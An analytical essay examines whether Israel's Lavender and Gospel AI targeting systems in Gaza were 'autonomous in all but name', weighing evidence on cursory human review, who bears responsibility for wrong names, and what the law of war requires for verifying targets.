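The army's other reply is that a field commander must also approve every target, as its spokesman Nadav Shoshani said in a statement reported by Seed Daily. In September 2026, security officials acknowledged to Ben Kimon that the army uses various algorithms to incriminate targets, which it had denied in its 2024 statement to Abraham. They said at least two people handle each target, even with the most advanced tools.

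How much a second reviewer helps depends on what he can see. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 names are mistakes. If the first reviewer catches half of them and the second independently catches half of the rest, 25 remain. If the second sees only that a colleague has approved the name, 50 remain. If both only listen for a man's voice, 80 remain, and adding more listeners would not lower the number. Senior Israeli commanders may often have seen little more than a colleague's approval, because their reports did not mark which findings came from an algorithm.

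The collateral-damage check, which The Jerusalem Post stresses, could save a misidentified man. Suppose 100 of 1,000 planned strikes were aimed at the wrong man, and the check stopped 300 of the 1,000 because too many civilians were in the house. If the mistakes were spread evenly, it would stop 30 of those 100. The other 70 would be among the 700 strikes that remained, so the error rate would still be 10%.

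Colonel A., the pilot who disputed the film's claim about 500 deaths without having seen the film, told Eichner that the army disqualifies a target if anything about it is uncertain, and that a colonel or more senior officer usually makes the final decision on how to strike. This rule is hard to reconcile with the blanket permission that Abraham's sources described, because a tenth of the names on the list were known to be wrong, which made every name uncertain until someone had examined it. A colonel can act on a doubt only if an earlier reviewer has checked for problems and reported the doubt.

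## Why do critics say the systems were autonomous in all but name?

Critics who describe Lavender and the Gospel this way rely mainly on the officers' accounts of cursory approval. They argue that an officer who accepts a name without looking at the evidence has not really decided anything. If nobody else looked either, the software's output determined who became a target. Set out in steps, the argument is:

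1. A person, and not a machine, should decide whom an army kills.
2. A person decides only if their judgement could change the outcome.
3. When officers approved Lavender's names in bulk, their judgement could rarely change the outcome, because they had no duty to form one.
4. Lavender therefore selected the targets in effect, whatever the officers' formal role.
5. Software that selects targets in effect is autonomous in all but name.

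The best-known critics argue for something like the first four steps and then decline to call the systems autonomous.

### Who makes the argument

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human separately makes and carries out the decision to strike. The coalition still thinks Lavender shows two of the main problems with such weapons: people lose meaningful control over the use of force, and software reduces human beings to data points. It took a similar position on the Gospel in *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*. Human Rights Watch says the tools "present similar problems", since their users cannot check how the software reached its results and may trust those results because they look accurate and unbiased.

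Both organisations have campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, so they had every reason to use the label if they thought it fitted. Instead, Stop Killer Robots has widened its mandate to include targeting and decision-support software. Article 36, a British disarmament group, also distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, it calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are rules to prevent such systems from becoming the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

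Several scholars argue that faster targeting erodes human control. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, describes the Gospel in 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine* as "automation in the name of industrial scale productivity in target generation". Writing the day after Abraham's report on Lavender, the lawyers Bo and Dorsey (2024) quote her in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* as saying that faster targeting leaves reviewers less and less room for judgement. They add that the speed and scale of target nomination "may make human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless".

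Other writers use the word "autonomous" but apply it to different things. Schwarz writes that systems like Lavender are not autonomous weapons but make the process of killing "progressively more autonomous". She also says in the same article that autonomous warfare "is already here". Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer at King's College London, told +972 Magazine that he was struck by the "degree of autonomy and reliability" the army had given the technology. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* goes furthest, citing the Gaza target lists as evidence that autonomous weapons are already in use and saying machines are making "split-second life-or-death decisions". That description is wrong even on the officers' account, in which Lavender scored people in advance and an officer then accepted each name.

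### How the wording developed

None of these critics uses the phrase "autonomous in all but name", but similar wording has appeared since 2024. In July 2024, a draft used by UN experts in negotiations over autonomous weapons extended the usual definition to weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed the extension as a way to close loopholes. The draft was about weapons, so it did not obviously cover Lavender, but it relied on the critics' main idea that a human contribution can be too slight to count.

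The closest equivalent comes from a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that armies could at worst use decision-support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons. Operators would then have only nominal oversight, passively approving whatever the system recommended. Blanchard and Bruun say that without good controls, a system like the Gospel "could tip towards the functional automation of targeting decisions", but they do not say that this happened in Gaza.

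By June 2026 this criticism was common. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, wrote of the "nominal inclusion of a human decisionmaker". That same month, a coalition of campaign groups including Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned that keeping a human in the loop risked "rubber-stamping" killing at much greater speed and scale, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

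CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* puts the coalition's argument more carefully, saying that human review may become a formality if software produces targets too fast for anyone to review them properly. The pace alone probably did not make review a formality in Gaza, so if it was one, that was largely because commanders allowed it.

### Should a person decide?

The Israeli army says that only humans select targets and approve strikes. It does not dispute that a person should decide whom it kills, but it disagrees with the critics about whether people really did.

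B., the senior officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, comes closer to rejecting the principle that a human should decide. He trusted the statistics more than he trusted a grieving soldier, and if software made fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. Critics have reasons for wanting a human decision that do not depend on the error rate. Article 36 says that legal frameworks rely on "moments of morally engaged human decision-making", and Stop Killer Robots objects to treating people as data points even when the data is right. Neither reason will persuade someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths, but that person cannot use Lavender's record to argue against human decisions, because nobody has published an error rate for Israeli targeting by hand to compare it with.

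### What it takes to decide

One test of whether a person decides is whether their judgement could change the outcome. A better test is whether the result of the whole review depends on somebody's assessment of the evidence about that particular man. An officer who rejected every tenth name without reading it would change many outcomes without judging anybody. Another officer might study a file for an hour and reject the name, but change nothing because a colleague then approved it.

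By this test, B. did decide something, because the result depended on his judgement of the target's sex. He was supposed to reject a target who turned out to be a woman. But he did not judge whether the man was a fighter. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) describes the general mistake as assuming that a person who authorises an attack must be able to assess properly whether it is lawful.

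A defender of the army could reply that a human chose the targets earlier, when officers were given blanket permission to adopt the lists. Whoever gave that permission knew the sample's error rate and could have refused. On this view, B. was only carrying out the choice.

But the user of an autonomous weapon makes much the same kind of choice. Blanchard and Bruun explain that people make general decisions in advance, for example about types of target, and the weapon applies them to particular targets during the attack. A commander who approves everyone above a threshold has also approved a type of target without knowing who will fit it. So approving a threshold in advance does little to distinguish Lavender from an autonomous weapon.

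Before the bomb fell, Israeli officers had the target's name and address, which the user of an autonomous weapon normally lacks. They could therefore look at the individual case, but according to B., they were not required to.

### How to tell whether a reviewer decides

Schwarz cites a report on Project Maven, the American targeting system, in which an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. An officer learning the system described the work as "Accept. Accept, Accept." A high approval rate does not by itself show that officers are failing to check the targets, because an officer with a very accurate list should accept nearly everything on it.

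Five invented reviewers go through the earlier example of 1,000 names, in which 100 are mistakes and 20 of those are women:

| Reviewer | Correct names approved | Mistaken names approved | Share of all names approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Rejects every tenth name without reading it | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Is careful but fallible | 855 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Checks only that the target is male | 900 | 80 | 98% |
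| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 100% |

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer judged the names. With 90% of the names correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 90% of them, and so would someone who rejected every tenth name without judging anyone. If 99% had been correct, the perfect reviewer would have approved 99%.

A more useful measure is the gap between the share of correct names a reviewer approves and the share of mistaken ones. The careful reviewer approves 95% of the correct names and 20% of the mistaken ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. The reviewer who rejects every tenth name has no gap. The reviewer who checks for a male target has a gap of 20 points, but only because he rejects the women and approves every man.

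No rate of refusal proves that a reviewer is deciding, but a very low rate is suspicious if the list is known to be wrong much more often. In the army's own sample, about one name in ten was wrong. If officers had then refused only one name in a hundred, they would have let through nine in ten of the wrong names even if every refusal was correct. Nobody has published how many of Lavender's names officers refused because they doubted that the man was a fighter.

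The army could also test whether its reviewers follow the score or the evidence by giving them old files in which the two are changed separately. Suppose reviewers approve 48 of 50 men with a high score and almost no incriminating evidence, but only five of 50 with a low score and strong evidence against them. Those reviewers are following the score. If the numbers were reversed, they would be following the evidence, and it would be fair to say that they were deciding. The drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues used a similar method, in which the robot's assessments were random.

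A cruder test is whether a short program could have replaced the reviewer. According to the officers, a junior suspect became a target if his score was above the threshold and he was male, and the army could then bomb his house if he was at home and the civilian estimate was within the limit. A few lines of code could check all four conditions, so if officers applied only these rules, replacing them with the program would have changed almost none of the strikes. By contrast, replacing the perfect reviewer in the table with a program that approved everything would have changed the result for 100 names.

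### Did judgement change who became a target?

B. said it hardly ever did, and the blanket permission meant that he was following instructions. Christopher Elliott similarly wrote in Opinio Juris that tools built to help analysts became "a validation tool" in the first weeks of the war.

The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an even stronger claim from an earlier Middle East Eye report. An Israeli intelligence source reportedly said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target. Taken literally, this would mean that some targets had no human review, which neither B. nor the army says. The source may have meant a thorough review, or a review of every name on the list and not just those the army attacked. The remark is weak evidence because it is vague and indirect.

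Other testimony shows people using their discretion, for example by lowering the threshold or adding names to a tracking program on their own initiative. These choices affected who died, though none involved asking whether a particular man was a fighter. A program would have needed further instructions to replace the people who made them.

Officers told The New York Times that some stricter units required a man to be overheard talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing, so a high score alone did not make him a target. The third step of the critics' argument is therefore well supported for B.'s team and others like it, false for some other units, and unproven for the army as a whole.

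There is less evidence for the same claim about the Gospel. One member of the targeting directorate complained of haste, but nobody has described blanket permission to adopt the Gospel's suggestions or an equivalent of the check for a male target. People themselves also seem to have made the main choice about high-rises. Critics often discuss the two systems together, which makes the case about the Gospel look stronger than it is.

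### "No weapon chose or struck by itself"

The simplest objection is that Lavender is not a weapon. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, says in *AI-based targeting in Gaza* (2024) that such software is technically different from autonomous weapons. Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose research criticizes Israel's use of Lavender, agrees in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender is "not an attack system".

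Blanchard and Bruun explain why the difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters for safety. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person accepts the result and acts on it. Even a careless officer might not act, because he is ill, suspicious or busy with something else.

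Critics can reply that an autonomous system doesn't have to be a single machine. Article 36 (2025) argued that a definition should not require all of a weapon's functions to be in one physical unit, because in practice they may be spread across several. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from UN experts, refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. Under this approach, Lavender, the tracking software and the aircraft might count as parts of one system.

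Several people still act between the score and the explosion. To call the combination autonomous, critics would have to show that all of them contributed too little to count, including the crew who flew to the house and released the bomb. This is not plausible for the attack itself, because a crew knows it is dropping a bomb on a building and can refuse.

The crew that carried out a strike did not choose the person it targeted. In modern air forces, different people usually select a target and attack it, so the crew has to trust that somebody else has checked. Critics can accept that humans carried out every attack and still argue that software selected some of the people they attacked, a narrower claim that is much easier to defend.

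### "A commander decided later"

The army's main answer is that a commander had to authorise each strike after intelligence staff had accepted the target. If commanders used that power, they made a real decision.

However, deciding whether to bomb a house tonight is different from deciding whether the man inside is a fighter. A commander who considers only the civilian estimate leaves the second decision to the earlier reviewers, and if they left it to Lavender, no human decided whether the man was a fighter.

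The objection shows that critics overstate their case when they say Lavender determined who died. By 10 November the army had attacked only a minority of the men Lavender had marked, so something else must have determined which ones it attacked first. According to the officers, this mostly depended on who came home and whether the estimate of civilian deaths was below the limit. Lavender therefore made men eligible for attack, and tracking alerts, numerical limits and human choices then determined which of them the army attacked.

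### "That would make every bureaucracy autonomous"

People in organisations often sign things they have not checked. A bank manager approves loans that a formula recommends, and a general signs a target list that his staff prepared. If cursory approval made a process autonomous, much of ordinary administration would count as autonomous too.

Critics have a good answer to the example of the general. If an analyst has examined each man on the list, then a person has decided each case, even if the general who signed it has not. When B. accepted a name, neither an analyst nor anyone else had considered that man. His approval rested on a score, a threshold and a blanket permission.

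The bank manager is a harder case, because nobody may have considered the loan applicant either. Armies can also do without individual judgement without using AI. Schwarz compares Lavender with what she describes as an American rule from the drone campaigns of around 2010, under which all men of military age were potential targets. A clerk with a list of residents could apply such a rule by hand. We would blame the people who made and followed the rule, and we wouldn't call the clerk's list autonomous.

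This objection is a good reason not to call the systems "autonomous", at least when people use the word only to mean that nobody considered the individual case. But the underlying complaint still holds, because killing a man for fitting a rule, without checking whether the rule is right about him, is just as bad when a clerk applies the rule.

Software can quickly apply a rule to 2.3 million people, which clerks could not do. And when a program learns the rule from examples, there may be no written version for anyone to read and object to. An officer could see at once what was wrong with a written rule that "every adult man is a target", but could not easily tell that a program had started to treat rescue workers' calls as suspicious.

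### Autonomous at what?

Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if autonomy comes in degrees and applies to particular tasks. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) says autonomy typically refers to functions a system can perform without human intervention, such as intelligence analysis, movement or targeting. So a system can be autonomous at one task and depend entirely on people for another.

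The same equipment can also be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which detects and selects a target and then, in manual mode, leaves the operator to decide whether to fire, but in automatic mode fires without waiting for the operator. They conclude that any line between the two categories may have to depend on how an army uses a system. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly attributes the problem with Lavender and the Gospel less to their design than to how the Israeli army has used them.

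Dividing the process into tasks shows how much depends on whose account is true:

| Task | If the officers are right | If the army is right |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a junior suspect forward | Lavender, with a threshold set by officers | An analyst, who may consult Lavender |
| Judging whether he is a fighter | Lavender, apart from the check that the target is male | An analyst examines the evidence, and an authorised officer approves the target |
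| Estimating civilian deaths | Software, with a short calculation | Staff, using all reasonably available information |
| Deciding whether those deaths are acceptable | A fixed limit set by commanders | A commander, for each strike |
| Dropping the bomb | An aircrew | An aircrew |

If the officers are right, Lavender identified junior suspects with almost no human intervention in the units and weeks they describe. It would be reasonable to call that de facto autonomy in identification. But commanders chose the fixed limit on civilian deaths and could have chosen a lower one, so following it rigidly was a failure of human judgement, not an example of machine autonomy.

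Even then, the argument would not apply to strikes on senior commanders, whom people chose as targets, or to strikes cleared by the officer in *NAZA* who had listened to the families at home, and it would be false to call those decisions autonomous.

If the army is right, the argument fails at its third step, because analysts' judgement could change the outcome every time and Lavender was an ordinary decision-support system. It could still have had a great deal of influence, since software that ranks people affects whom analysts consider. A careful analyst can remove a man from the list but is unlikely to investigate someone the software never flagged. Lavender would have helped with the selection, but a person would still have had to be convinced before anyone became a target.

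The New York Times's sources suggest that both columns of the table describe real practice, but in different military units. An officer who had to hear a man discuss his role in Hamas before confirming him as a target was deciding whether the man was a fighter, while B. was not making that decision. Both may have been using the same version of Lavender, so either calling the software autonomous or denying it would misdescribe the work of one of them.

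## Does calling the systems autonomous shift blame from commanders to machines?

Calling the systems autonomous may lead people to blame the software for the deaths, and some of Israel's harshest critics dislike the term for this reason. Zhanpei Fang writes in *Ghost in a rhetorical machine* that "exactly zero human agency has been removed". She argues that debates about Lavender's accuracy distract from the people who had already decided what they wanted to do and used an algorithm to justify it.

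Abraham's own report on Lavender shows how easily a writer can attribute people's decisions to a machine. He writes in his introduction that thousands of people died "because of the AI program's decisions", but he then describes mostly decisions that people made.

### What people chose

The officers said their superiors chose to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, bomb these men at home, set limits on civilian deaths and let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining them. Officers also lowered the threshold for targeting someone on days when they were short of targets.

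Human reviews of targets were short partly because Israeli leaders wanted so many targets. The army struck about 1,500 in the first 48 hours of the war, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly criticized Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, for hitting so few. When Halevi said he did not have 5,000 targets, Netanyahu answered, "I don't care." The Israeli sociologist Ori Schwarz recounts the exchange in a study of the army's use of AI, based partly on interviews with reserve officers. He also cites reports from 2019 that soldiers in the new targeting directorate felt pressure to skip in-depth examination, and that the most productive teams earned days off.

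Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem, but that how the army used it came down to "human decisions".

Still, calling something autonomous does not have to excuse anyone. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, and people blame whoever laid them. Khaldoun Khelil, writing for the Center for International Policy, accuses Israel of giving its systems "the power to choose targets". He thinks the army shifted responsibility to a machine that nobody can judge or punish. A 2024 essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, similarly argues that Lavender lent credibility to what were ultimately human decisions.

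In its published statements, the Israeli army has not used the software as an excuse and insists that people made every decision. But this position can protect senior commanders, just as blaming the software could, by shifting blame to the junior officers at the screen. The army says that relying on Lavender alone breached protocol. If so, the fault lies with the officers who skipped a step, but Abraham's sources say they had permission to skip it.

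### Was the killing intentional?

Abraham told Screen Daily in September 2026 that the bombing of family homes was "not a bug or a mistake" but a feature of how the system worked. He said the army had mapped every home in Gaza before the war. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he said he investigates protocols because they implicate the prime minister and the chief of staff, while a report about one soldier's crime implicates only the soldier.

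One of his sources in 2023 also held people responsible. Democracy Now! (2023) quoted the source as saying that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that "it wasn't a big deal for her to be killed".

Noah Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion from the army's equipment. He writes for RUSI that Israel has large stocks of precision munitions with different warheads and can limit the destruction when it wants to. He says this indicates that most civilian harm from its air strikes is "intentional and accounted for". He may overstate how freely the army could choose, since Abraham's sources said precise bombs were in short supply, but the army still chose to keep them for more important targets.

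"Intentional" can mean that the army foresaw the deaths and accepted them, or that it wanted them. The civilian estimates are good evidence that it foresaw them, but wanting them is much harder to prove. Abraham and Szor argue in +972 Magazine that the killing was itself the aim, partly because the target was often not at home. But an army that wanted only the target, and did not check where he was, would also have bombed houses he had left. Their better evidence is the officer who heard families at home and said he understood that the objective was to destroy, though he was describing his own understanding and not quoting an order.

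Sebastian Ben Daniel makes the broader case in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay published in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2026. He argues that Israel's leaders intended the destruction first and that AI supplied the means. He also argues that precision became a reason to use more force. As Israeli bombs grew more accurate, he writes, they killed more people who were not the intended targets. He cites Netanyahu's demand for 5,000 targets, which shows that the prime minister wanted more strikes than the army could supply, but not that he wanted more civilians to die.

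Defenders of the army reject the charge of intent. In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, the commentator Alex Grobman (2026) argues that judging a strike requires weighing the collateral estimate against the importance of the target, the urgency of the threat and the alternatives the commander had. Like other critics of the film, he adds that counting civilians at risk does not prove indifference to them, and that the witnesses saw only part of the process. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

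Grobman is right that an estimate of 20 deaths does not reveal a commander's motive, but it does not show concern for civilians either. The orders that raised the limits are better evidence of what the leadership was willing to accept, and they do not depend on the film's witnesses.

### "The machine did it coldly"

Fang assumes that people would have acted in much the same way without the software. Others think it changed what people were willing to do. They often quote B., who said in praise of the machine that it "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. In The Conversation's account, he was talking about carrying out large numbers of strikes, but he may also have meant that the strikes were easier to live with.

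In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz answer defenders of autonomous weapons, who often point out that machines do not rape, panic or take revenge. They argue that coldness might also be dangerous, because many of history's worst killings were methodical. In the Second Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress by the body count, which rewarded soldiers for counting almost anyone as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz call this systematic killing. They expect autonomous weapons to weaken restraint in some of the same ways, though they do not claim that the weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

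For the psychology, they turn to Herbert Kelman, an American scholar of atrocities who in 1973 described three processes that make people less reluctant to kill:

- Authorization: people go along with an act because an authority has approved it, without really making a decision themselves. Renic and Schwarz think a computer that seems more capable than its users can have this authority, whatever their rank.
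- Routinization: the work becomes a series of repeated steps. People have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right, and they concentrate on doing each step properly.
- Dehumanization: the victims stop counting as people, and those who kill them stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

B.'s account fits this description well. He had blanket permission, repeated one small check dozens of times a day, and said he had no added value as a human. Another officer called the junior suspects "garbage targets".

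Renic and Schwarz wrote *Crimes of Dispassion* about autonomous weapons, but soon extended the argument to the Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023). They accept that the Gospel is not a fully autonomous weapon and say that this is little comfort. They care about whether the people involved are committed to restraint, and they think systems built for speed and scale work against that commitment. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's ideas to examine "moral deskilling", the worry that people lose the capacity for moral judgements they no longer have to make.

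Some of the evidence doesn't fit this theory well. The officer who listened to families at home knew exactly whom the bomb would kill, and he still cleared the strikes. Renic and Schwarz themselves note that many American drone operators felt close to the people they watched and suffered for it, and that the dehumanization in that programme was mainly a matter of policy. Their historical cases also show that commanders can organise cold killing with only a quota.

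Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, objects in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that Renic and Schwarz are unclear about whether machines could ever do better than people. They seem sometimes to reject the comparison itself and sometimes to predict that the machines would do worse. The comparison matters because civilians would seem to have little reason to prefer an angry soldier to a cold program that marks fewer of them as targets. One officer told Ori Schwarz that he had run a live test in which the AI was right more often than intelligence officers in most cases. Even if he was correct, a large enough increase in strikes could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

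Ori Schwarz thinks the software also made people more willing to bomb by giving them reasons. Israeli officers and lawyers expect each air strike to have a legitimate target, so the army could not order crews to flatten a neighbourhood, but it could give them a separate reason to bomb each building. A senior intelligence officer described to him a hypothetical strike on a missile hidden under a housing complex, which would kill hundreds of civilians. The officer said the target "gives me the moral cover". Abraham says in the +972 Magazine podcast that he met the same attitude among officers from Israel's political centre and left, who needed to hear that a strike had some military objective, however unconvincing.

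This claim is more specific than the one about moral distance, and the interviews support it better. But nobody knows whether the pilots would have refused without those reasons.

### Did AI cause the scale of the bombing?

People who say that AI was responsible for the bombing may mean quite different things:

| Account | What it says about leaders | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
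| AI caused the scale | They wanted so many strikes because software offered so many targets | Records showing that they raised their goals after seeing the lists, and that units without the software asked for fewer strikes |
| AI enabled a scale already wanted | They wanted thousands of strikes but lacked the targets | Demands for more targets that came before the lists, and a slower pace wherever the software was unavailable |
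| AI made little difference | They would have bombed about as much anyway, with weaker justifications | A similar pace and similar civilian deaths in strikes that did not use the systems |

The order of events supports the view that AI enabled what leaders already wanted. They allowed strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters on the afternoon of 7 October, and officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks later. But the army had used software to find suspects before the war, so its leaders may have chosen an ambitious policy because they knew they could carry it out. One of Abraham's sources told him that once the army suspected there were 40,000 militants, each with a house, it began to aspire to 40,000 houses. That is some evidence that a long list of suspects can lead an army to want more strikes, although the same source said the emphasis on quantity came first.

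Strikes that did not depend on the software also became deadlier, as the attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar in 2014 and 2023 suggest. People chose to attack high-rises and other power targets. Neither required AI, so the software is a poor explanation for why the army accepted more civilian deaths in each strike.

Ground troops needed even less justification to fire. An air force interviewee told Ori Schwarz that the air force would refuse a ground commander's request to strike a house because it spoiled his view, but that the commander could then ask a nearby tank crew to fire three shells at it, and they would not ask why. The claim that AI made little difference is plausible, at least for destruction by ground troops.

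By its own figures, the Israeli army hit nearly 540 targets a day from the air in the first five days of the war and about 410 a day over the next 30. Its fastest bombing therefore came before officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists in bulk, which is evidence against the idea that Lavender determined the pace of the bombing from the start. According to Ori Schwarz, the army announced on 2 November that it had attacked 12,000 targets and produced 1,200 new ones. If that was its whole wartime production, the other 10,800 strikes must have hit older targets, places it had already struck, or targets it did not count as new. But it began the war with only several thousand targets on file, some of which the Gospel may have suggested, so the figures are hard to reconcile.

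Lavender's contribution is clearest for junior suspects, because the army could hardly have marked so many of them by hand. Without it, the army could still have bombed thousands of buildings, but it could not have linked so many of them to a named man.

The deaths may be impossible to divide between the software and the army's rules, because their effects multiply. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and kills one civilian per strike. If its leaders loosen the rules so that each strike kills five, the daily toll rises from 100 to 500. If software triples the number of strikes and the rules stay the same, the toll rises to 300. If both happen, it rises to 1,500. Of the 1,400 additional deaths, the looser rules alone would have caused 400 and the software alone 200. The other 800 happen only because the army changed both.

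### Who is responsible for a wrong name?

Consider a rescue worker whom Lavender marked because its developers had treated his colleagues as operatives. Several people contributed to his death, and they knew and controlled different things:

- The designers chose the examples and could have warned users that "Hamas operative" included civilian employees. They did not set the threshold or decide what the army would do with the names.
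- The analyst who added him to a tracking program exposed him to attack. One source added people on his own initiative, so he cannot say that he was only following a list.
- The officer who approved his name knew that about one name in ten was wrong. He was under pressure to hurry and had permission not to look further, which lessens his blame, but he could have read the file or refused.
- The commanders who gave that permission, set the limits on civilian deaths and demanded more targets could have changed the whole process. If they knew the error rate, they bear the most responsibility.

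A person who sets a limit for thousands of strikes has decided more than anyone who handles a single name, and so has more to answer for. An interviewee in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* calls sitting in an office and setting such limits for an algorithm "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". That may be how it feels, but it does not make the person setting the limits less responsible. One person's guilt also does not reduce another's, so a commander is no less responsible because the officer below him should have refused.

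Philosophers have asked whether anyone would be responsible when a machine makes an unexpected mistake. Robert Sparrow described this possible responsibility gap for autonomous weapons in 2007. Kozlovski writes that the result may be "a blameless tragedy", because no individual had both the control and the knowledge that moral blame requires.

Most of Lavender's mistakes do not leave a gap in responsibility. Nobody knew which names were wrong, but according to the officers, the army knew how many errors to expect. A man who sends out 1,000 parcels knowing that 100 contain poison cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know which ones. Even if the army did not intend civilian deaths, it would still be responsible, because people are also answerable for risks they knowingly impose on others.

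A small gap in responsibility may remain if the developers never told commanders how loosely they had defined an operative, and the staff who checked the sample used the same definition. No commander would then have known about the rescue workers. Even so, someone should have asked, so this looks more like negligence than a blameless tragedy. Heller argues that such a gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when human soldiers make honest mistakes.

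Proving who was responsible for a particular death is much harder. If a report to a commander did not say which findings came from software, he can plausibly claim he did not know what he was relying on, and an investigator may be unable to disprove it.

According to one of Ori Schwarz's interviewees, a senior officer proposed sending the highest-scoring objects directly to the aircraft without human approval, arguing that an error rate below 1% was legitimate. The army rejected the idea, partly because officers wanted a person in the loop "so we won't have mistakes without owners". But holding someone responsible for a mistake does little good if he had no real chance to prevent it. An officer like B. would take the blame for a process that his superiors designed.

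Scharf and Bazzy want courts to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander could be responsible for them much as he is for his soldiers. This would treat the software almost as an agent, but would make it harder for the commander to escape blame.

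## Does the law of war require more than a brief human approval?

The law of war sets no minimum time for approving a target, and its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether or not people call the weapon autonomous. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a rocket launcher, but it is very unlikely to be enough to assess a man at home with his family, unless somebody else has already examined the evidence that he is a fighter. The legal argument about Lavender therefore depends largely on whether anybody examined that evidence beforehand.

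### How sure must an attacker be?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the treaty, but *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states that have not signed. Stop Killer Robots points out in its criticism of Lavender that attackers must also treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about his status.

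Neither rule gives a percentage of certainty. If any doubt ruled out an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, because commanders are almost never certain. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, describes the standard as "reasonable grounds to believe" that the target is lawful. What is reasonable depends on the target and the pace of the battle. He writes that a rocket launcher can be quick to verify, but a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time demands "far greater effort".

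Schmitt defends both systems against much of the criticism, but the practice B. described seems to fall short of his standard. The junior suspects were at home, not fighting, and B. checked only that they were men.

A list that is 90% right may not give reasonable grounds for attacking everyone on it, though a commander might argue that it does, and it may be better than a lot of battlefield intelligence. The 90% was an average, and names just above the threshold were probably wrong more often. The sample was also reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is not the legal test.

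Human Rights Watch's more basic objection is that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. The objection is right if a high score is enough to classify someone as a target, but it goes too far if the score only determines whose file an analyst opens first.

### What was feasible?

A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. A precaution that halved the number of mistakes on a list of 1,000 people would spare 100 people if 20% of the names were wrong, but only five if 1% were wrong. It could be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second.

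An army can't make this comparison without knowing its error rate. According to the officers, the Israeli army found that Lavender's error rate was 10%, then treated that result as a reason to check less, which is the opposite of what Wolf's reasoning implies.

Most legal writing about such software concentrates on the person at the screen. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies throughout the process, and his stages correspond to choices that the army reportedly made with Lavender:

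- Deciding who is a lawful target: were civilian employees of Hamas's government included?
- Choosing a method: would analysts working without the software have made fewer mistakes?
- Choosing the features: sharing a chat group with a militant does not make anyone a lawful target, so how strongly does it predict membership?
- Setting the threshold: how many more civilians would a lower one include?
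- Reviewing the result: could an officer have checked something the software had not considered?
- Locating the man: was he really with his phone?

Wolf counts checking that the target was male as a precaution, because the software had not yet used the target's sex. But the law requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, so taking one is not enough to comply.

A longer check looks feasible, since only a few dozen analysts a day could have spent an hour on each target the army attacked. The army might answer that it lacked that many qualified people, or that they were busy with the urgent search for hostages and rocket crews. Records showing this could justify shorter reviews for a time. A political demand for thousands of targets would be a much weaker excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that an army that deliberately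 shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

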